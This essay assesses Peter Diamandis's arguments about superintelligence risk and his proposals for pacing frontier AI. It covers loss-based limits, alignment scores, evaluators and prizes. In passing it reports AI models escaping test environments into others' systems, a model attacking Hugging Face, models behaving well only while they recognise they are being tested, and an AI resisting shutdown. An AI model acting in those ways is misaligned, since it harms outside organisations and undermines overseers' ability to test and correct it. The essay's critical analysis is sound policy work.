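Even if someone is bound to build superintelligence, the timing still matters. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of those alive. If we assume, generously, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and count only people alive today, a year's delay means that 0.75 per cent of them die, while a catastrophe kills them all. The delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 15 per cent to 14.

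On these assumptions, about 15 per cent of people would die because of a twenty-year delay. That equals the entire risk, so a longer delay could not be justified even if it made AI completely safe. Modest progress on safety would be enough to justify a delay of a year or two. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold for acceptable risk would halve. It would fall much further if we also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent. By November 2026 Diamandis favoured slowing gains in the most capable models.

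Nobody knows the true risk, and some estimates are well above Musk's. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, as putting the chance at 10 per cent within twenty years on one occasion and at more than 50 per cent on another. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Like Diamandis, Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

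### Why would a superintelligence be benevolent?

Diamandis writes that "we are raising a new form of intelligence". He has explored this idea with Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, a laboratory for ambitious projects. In *AI Expert's Urgent Wake-Up Call*, a Moonshots episode recorded in 2023, Gawdat compared AI to the infant Superman, who might have become a villain if a different family had raised him. Gawdat argued that all of us are AI's parents, because it learns its values from data about how people behave.

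Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older versions of the company's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to hold also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits.

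So upbringing does matter, and explanations seem to work better than drilling. The result also lends some support to one of Diamandis's odder concerns, which he discussed on Into the Impossible: that dystopian stories in the training data may make AI more dangerous. But AI is less reliable than a child at applying a lesson to new situations. A child who learns not to hit her brother usually works out that she shouldn't hit the neighbours' children either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

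Children also have a capacity for affection that their parents did not have to design. Gawdat hopes that AI will learn ethics from the example the rest of us set, but a few researchers chose the lessons in the Anthropic experiments, so the results are better evidence of what a developer can teach on purpose.

Gawdat's other argument is that greater intelligence brings greater respect for life. On the 2025 podcast, he reasoned that the universe tends towards disorder, that intelligence creates order, and that the highest intelligence does so with the least waste. As intelligence increases, he said, it passes through a valley where people are clever enough to lead a nation but too stupid to talk to its enemies. An AI past this valley would refuse an order to kill a million people and settle the dispute with the enemy's AI in a microsecond.

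This argument confuses means with ends. An efficient agent wastes little in pursuing any goal, and its goal may not include preserving people. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. In Diamandis's *AGI Is Here You Just Don't Realize It Yet* (2025), Gawdat himself treated intelligence as a neutral force. He also mentioned on the later podcast that AI might kill people without noticing them, as a walker treads on an ant hill. His valley also makes the theory hard to test. Humans are the most intelligent animals and have wiped out many other species, but Gawdat can reply that humans are still in the valley, and nobody has observed an intelligence on the far side.

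Diamandis expects AI to become wise as well as clever. He told the physicist Brian Keating that village elders are wise because they have seen many situations play out, whereas a superintelligence could simulate a hundred billion and pick the one with the best outcome. Keating replied that wisdom also takes judgement. An AI could use good simulations to predict the results of its actions, but not to decide whose idea of "best" to use.

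The comparison with a mother and infant comes from Hinton. A mother is far more intelligent than her baby, Diamandis writes, yet she wants only the best for it. This reverses Gawdat's analogy, since humanity is now the baby. Diamandis leaves out a difficulty that Hinton admitted when he proposed the idea in August 2025. Hinton said developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, but he did not know how they could do it. Mothers evolved those instincts over millions of years because babies whose mothers neglected them were less likely to survive, and AI has no such history.

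Diamandis also hopes that humans and AI will merge. He describes a "centaur", human and AI together, and his summit conversation with Musk covered Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. The timing is a problem, because Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 but the merger only by 2045, so most people could spend up to sixteen years alongside more capable machines without having merged with them. Neuralink implanted its first human volunteer in January 2024, and its early users were people with paralysis who wanted to control a computer. Merging would also give more power to whoever merged without making them kinder, and that includes the malicious people Diamandis fears.

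### Gawdat's forecast for the transition

Gawdat believes that AI will eventually save humanity, but he expects people to do terrible things with it first. In February 2025 he told Diamandis that this dystopian period would last roughly five to seven years. By August he had extended it to twelve to fifteen years, in The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). He said the period was inevitable and that the clear decline would start in 2027. He expects people's use of AI to cause war, mass unemployment and surveillance, and he thinks this will end when humans hand control to the machines.

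On the podcast with Kotler, he also predicted a "drastic event" within two to three years, which might be an economic shock or, at worst, something that kills millions of people.

Diamandis promises abundance by 2035, but by Gawdat's later dates that would be in the middle of the dystopia, which would last until about 2039 to 2042. Gawdat's dates deserve little weight, since he doubled the length of the period within six months. A bigger problem for Diamandis is that Gawdat is counting on machines to become benevolent and end the dystopia, although nobody knows how to make sure that they do. Gawdat said on Moonshots that nobody has a technical answer to the existential risk, so people might as well concentrate on the immediate dangers.

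Kotler asked Gawdat and Diamandis whether they would move to a planet where AI was developing a tenth as fast. Gawdat said he would go back to 2016. Diamandis said that AI today has "all the upside and very little downside", but that he was very concerned about the next two to five years.

### The replies to Harari

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Diamandis replied to three points from a more sceptical opponent, the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had made them in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a video from Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review, in which he discussed superintelligence with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

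Diamandis reports Harari as saying that AI companies expect to build gods and keep them in slavery, but that real gods would not stay enslaved. Diamandis calls this a false dichotomy. He argues that a superintelligence could have godlike abilities and interests of its own and still support humanity. That is possible, but he gives no reason to expect it. He also doesn't rebut Harari's point that the companies could not expect to keep such a being under their command, because a superintelligence that helps people by choice isn't under their command either.

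Harari had suggested that abundance would come either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis's second reply is that an AI that wants more energy and computing power has every reason to help build fusion plants, solar farms in space and asteroid mines, which would also make food, water and healthcare cheaper for people. This is his best reply, because growth can benefit both sides. However, an AI could have good reason to build a power station without having any reason to share the electricity. American farmers grew much richer as they replaced their animals with tractors, but the number of horses and mules on farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Diamandis recognizes this problem, because he adds that humanity must write the AI's objectives. That means AI and humanity will prosper together only if developers have already solved alignment.

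Harari also thinks far less intelligent humans are unlikely to keep control of a superintelligence. "Maybe," Diamandis replies. "That's why control alone was never the goal." He wants alignment "measured and maximized ahead of everything else". An aligned AI might need no controlling, but people cannot correct an AI they cannot control. Developers would therefore have to get its goals right before it outgrew their control, and the goals would have to stay right as it changed. Yet Diamandis says in the same essay that no agreed, independent benchmark for alignment exists.

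### Fear and the news

Diamandis believes that much of the worry about AI comes from human psychology and the media. In *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic*, an episode of The James Altucher Show, he warned of a "pandemic of fear" and blamed it on Hollywood's dystopian stories and uncertainty about jobs. His answer to Hollywood is the Future Vision XPRIZE, which funds hopeful stories. In the November essay, he says the brain evolved to notice threats, so people pay "10 times more attention" to negative news than to positive.

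The bias is real, but he gives no source for the figure, and experiments on headlines have found a much smaller effect. Claire Robertson and colleagues, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), analysed tests in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. At that rate, a tenfold increase in clicks would take about a hundred extra negative words. Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir measured physical reactions to video news in seventeen countries for *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019). On average, people reacted more strongly to bad news, but reactions varied widely and many people showed no such bias.

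Diamandis also cites the Yale neuroscientist Amy Arnsten, who has shown that stress chemicals impair the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that plans and solves complex problems. He compares frightened societies to motorcyclists who stare at an obstacle and steer into it. Fear may well make people plan worse, which is a good reason to stay calm. But people also have to notice a danger to avoid it, as Diamandis learned from the Covid outbreak at his 2021 summit.

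People who are biased towards fear can still be right about a particular danger, and the only way to find out is to examine the danger itself. Even if Diamandis's figure were right and people overestimated the danger tenfold, Musk's 15 per cent would fall to 1.5 per cent. By the earlier calculation, removing a risk of that size would still justify a delay of almost two years.

Hinton and Hubinger also know AI from their own research, so a bias in what the public reads does little to explain their estimates. Experts can have other biases. X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, suggest that Musk and other AI leaders who now support calls for a slowdown may have selfish reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Diamandis's income gives him a motive to be optimistic about AI, but that doesn't prove him wrong either.

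Diamandis can be less patient with critics than his essay on Harari suggests. When Keating asked him about Adam Becker, a physicist and journalist who argues that Silicon Valley's utopian plans will lead to dystopia, he said, "what a loser". He then pointed to the charts at the back of *We Are as Gods*, which show falling child mortality, longer lives and wider literacy. The charts are good evidence that technology has made life better, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because people can only chart a history in which humanity survived.

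## What does he want AI companies and governments to do?

Diamandis now wants AI companies to improve their most capable models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and to publish figures that let outsiders check this. He had earlier told Robb Report that technological acceleration has no "velocity knob", and as late as August 2026 he was advising the industry to answer its critics with cheaper goods rather than safety pledges.

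### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and Harari signed, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI and had discussed AI with Diamandis on his podcast. Kurzweil objected that the letter's criterion was too vague and that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies and countries that did not.

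Diamandis is not known to have commented on the letter, and his friends disagreed about it, so their views don't indicate his. He believes that AI has no off switch, which suggests he would have thought a pause unworkable, but he could still have wanted one.

Even some people who now want a slowdown think the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what researchers would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the letter called on the laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing a body to test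 models before deployment in September 2026. That work did not require dangerous models to study, and the companies could have started it three years earlier.

### Open models and the race with China

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. Stability AI released its image generator this way in 2022. In conversations with Diamandis in 2023 and 2024, Mostaque argued for open language models too. He reasoned that schools, hospitals and governments will come to depend on AI, so they should be able to inspect it and adapt it to their own languages and records. Otherwise, he argued, a handful of companies will control everyone's AI tutor and doctor.

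Diamandis shares some of this worry. In June 2026 he complained that someone else decides how much intelligence people may use. At about that time, the American government was intervening in access to AI models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyberattack abilities. OpenAI also limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, before releasing it publicly on 9 July.

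It is reasonable to ask who makes such decisions and how anyone can appeal. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. That is a serious drawback for anyone who fears, as Diamandis does, that a malicious person will use AI to design a virus.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, worries more about who gets the technology. In a July 2025 interview with Diamandis on Moonshots, Schmidt said he expected superintelligence within ten years and warned that America might lack the electricity to build it. Earlier that year he had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, much as they guard nuclear material. They also predict that rivals would sabotage any country close to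 dominating AI, starting with cyberattacks and possibly going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction".

If they are right, racing ahead is dangerous even for the leading country. But their deterrent works only if each side can see how close the other is to superintelligence. A rival that guesses wrong might attack a country that was nowhere near it, or fail to notice one that was close.

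Diamandis's position on the race is less clear. In the first three steps of his November essay, he wants every leading laboratory to follow the same rules, but he doesn't explain how they would bind a Chinese one. The essay mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek only for its F in safety. The US government is also unlikely to reach an agreement with China soon. In early October President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Kurzweil's objection to the pause letter therefore also applies to Diamandis's plan.

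### "Nobody cares about alignment"

In his August essay on trust, Diamandis writes that 71 per cent of Americans oppose data centres in their own communities. By then, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, had ordered audits of new projects. He attributes the anger to money. "Nobody cares about alignment," he writes, arguing that people care instead about wages, the cost of living and executives getting extremely rich.

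His remedy is results that people can feel, such as a cancer diagnosis in minutes, a free tutor for every child, an electricity bill cut in half and a $400,000 house printed for $80,000. The house price would have to fall even further than he claimed in the spring, when his own percentages did not support the drop. He adds that no regulator will touch Anthropic if it starts curing diseases, but drug companies already cure diseases and are heavily regulated.

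Diamandis's evidence does not support "nobody", though money may well be the larger grievance. The poll figure shows that people oppose data centres but not why, and two of the reasons he lists for the public's distrust are about safety. One is that people have seen models escape containment, including an OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other is that they have seen companies hide a model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot verify what it is doing. He also mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had paused some of the company's training because safety systems could not keep up.

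Another follower had answered Diamandis's question about trust by suggesting that people be given ways to verify what companies do, which would make trust unnecessary. In August, Diamandis preferred the advice about results, but by November he was mostly asking for verification.

### The steps of 30 November

The first three steps in Diamandis's November essay concern what companies should build, measure and publish. He promises ten steps in the summary but eight in the heading. He wrote the essay the day after watching Harari's conversation with Suleyman, and he believes the next eighteen months will shape the century. He had given almost the same deadline when he introduced *Solve Everything* on his podcast, according to *The AI CEO Arrives*, a machine-written summary from StationLM.

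The two essays conflict less than their slogans suggest. In August he was describing what the public cares about, and in November what companies must get right. A company can both align its models and lower electricity bills. But he has changed his mind about what companies should show people. In August he dismissed the idea that safety pledges and alignment papers could win trust, but now he wants alignment figures every quarter and an alignment score with every new model. The Hugging Face attack alone cannot explain the change, because he already knew about it in August. Between the two essays, Amodei called for a slowdown and OpenAI proposed a way to measure one.

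Diamandis first wants companies to publish their AI's objective and its "constitution", a document setting out how it should behave. Anthropic already publishes one, and OpenAI has a similar document. He would make abundance, as he defines it, the objective. That doesn't specify what the AI must not do while pursuing it. An AI could pursue abundance faithfully and still resist being switched off, because it couldn't produce any once it was off.

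### A speedometer for AI

The second step is to pace the frontier, beginning with what Diamandis calls "a shared speedometer". He takes the idea from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of how well its models predict text they have not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is

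*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower *L*. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token would rise only from 49.7 to 50.7 per cent over that range. He proposes that companies agree not to cross certain limits until they can do something specific, such as replace today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

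Loss has one large advantage over computing power as a measure of progress. A limit on loss would cover gains from better algorithms, which let a company build a stronger model with the same chips and so escape a limit on computing power. The trend in loss also shows how little time there may be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss across thirteen OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company would take eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

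However, loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason and carry out tasks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from the second stage. If the 2023 letter had used loss to define "more powerful than GPT-4", companies could have made most of that progress without breaking the pause.

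Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Davidmanheim notes, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. For example, two models might each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39 per token. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss is only 0.69 per token, even though both predicted the word equally well. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test, and OpenAI's test uses its own private code.

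Diamandis got part of what he wanted within days, when Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Both companies now publish how fast their models are improving, though they have not agreed on a limit.

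### Testing by rivals and a score for alignment

As a safety check, Diamandis favours Musk's proposal that leading AI companies test each other's new models before release. He argues that competitors have a strong incentive to find each other's flaws. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate those flaws, since delaying a rival's product is worth money to them, or to go easy on a company that will soon be testing their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2025, when they tested each other's models, but those models had already been released.

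Tests before release can also come too late. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents too. A rule about release would not have prevented these accidents, because they happened during testing.

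The third step is for every leading company to report each quarter what share of its computing power goes to alignment. Diamandis cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power, which is a good argument for publishing the figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company allocates its computing, which is a start. But the companies would need a common definition of alignment work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could raise its reported share just by counting that training as alignment.

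Diamandis also wants independent evaluators to give every model a single alignment score. He finds only parts of one today: the Future of Life Institute grades companies (Anthropic ranked highest in summer 2026, with a C+), a test called MASK measures honesty, and Anthropic's Petri tool runs automated audits. Taylor, who set up the American government's centre for AI standards, makes a similar case for public, standardised tests in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), arguing that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to check it.

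Diamandis wants companies to compete on alignment as fiercely as they do on coding. A single alignment score would be easy for the public to understand, but companies would be tempted to train towards it. Anthropic's experiments with ethical dilemmas showed that a better score on one test may mean little. Evaluators could keep the questions secret, but Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only until the test is over, so passing is weaker evidence than it is in coding, where a program that passes its tests usually works.

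### Who would enforce it?

At present the companies would mostly have to enforce these steps on themselves. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord on safety. It calls for internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check the figures Diamandis wants companies to publish. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

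Amodei's plan deals with enforcement more directly. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, checking how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has committed to this and wants governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He acknowledges that they would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

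Embedded evaluators would fill the largest gap in Diamandis's proposal. Companies measure a model's loss in private, often months before releasing it, so rivals and regulators would not know that a company had crossed a limit unless someone inside reported it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can sit among a bank's employees because the law puts them there and the government can impose fines. He argues that an evaluator invited by Anthropic would work beside people earning several times as much and would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. He also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wider doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science they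 rely on.

Karpf's point about salaries is strong, and a legal mandate alone would not solve the problem. He and Amodei are closer on the need for law than he suggests, since Amodei asks governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The objection applies more strongly to Diamandis, whose speedometer and brakes depend on competitors keeping promises to one another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a possible remedy, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The securities industry runs that authority, but American law requires most stockbrokers to join it, and it can expel them. An AI equivalent with the same powers could enforce all three of Diamandis's steps on American companies.

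### Can prizes make AI safer?

Diamandis himself uses prizes to change what people build, and XPRIZE has run two large ones connected with AI. The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, announced in 2016, offered $5 million for using AI on a major social problem. Teams chose their own problems, so the judges had to compare unrelated projects. In 2021 they gave the $3 million first prize to Zzapp Malaria, an Israeli company whose software predicts where mosquitoes breed and directs workers to treat the water. The company and its partners reported that malaria cases fell by about half in a later pilot in São Tomé and Príncipe.

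The $10 million ANA Avatar XPRIZE, paid for by the airline All Nippon Airways, had a much clearer test. A judge who had never used a team's robot had to control it from another room to complete ten tasks, including using a drill and picking out a rough stone by touch. In November 2022 a team from the University of Bonn won $5 million after finishing all ten in under six minutes. The French company Pollen Robotics came second and went on to sell its robots to researchers. Hugging Face bought the company in 2025.

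Both prizes produced useful work, but neither had much influence on the direction of AI. Less than four weeks after the Avatar final, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was not the goal of any prize. Prize money is also small compared with what companies spend. If competitors spent sixteen times the prize money, as they did in Lindbergh's day, a $10 million prize would attract $160 million of work. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in a single funding round.

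On The James Altucher Show, Diamandis presented the Future Vision XPRIZE, a prize for hopeful stories. The prize might help with alignment by accident, since stories about well-behaved AIs improved Claude's conduct in Anthropic's experiments. But a few films would make little difference among everything else a model learns from, unless developers deliberately trained on them.

A prize could pay for the tools that pacing is meant to allow time to build, though it could not reward restraint itself, because nobody can win by declining to train a model. For example, judges could train a model to pursue a hidden goal and give the money to the first team that finds the goal. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, and three of the four teams succeeded. The judges would know the right answer, and $160 million would be a large sum for a field this small. However, the winners would have shown only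 that they can find a flaw somebody planted, and one that arises by itself may be harder to find.
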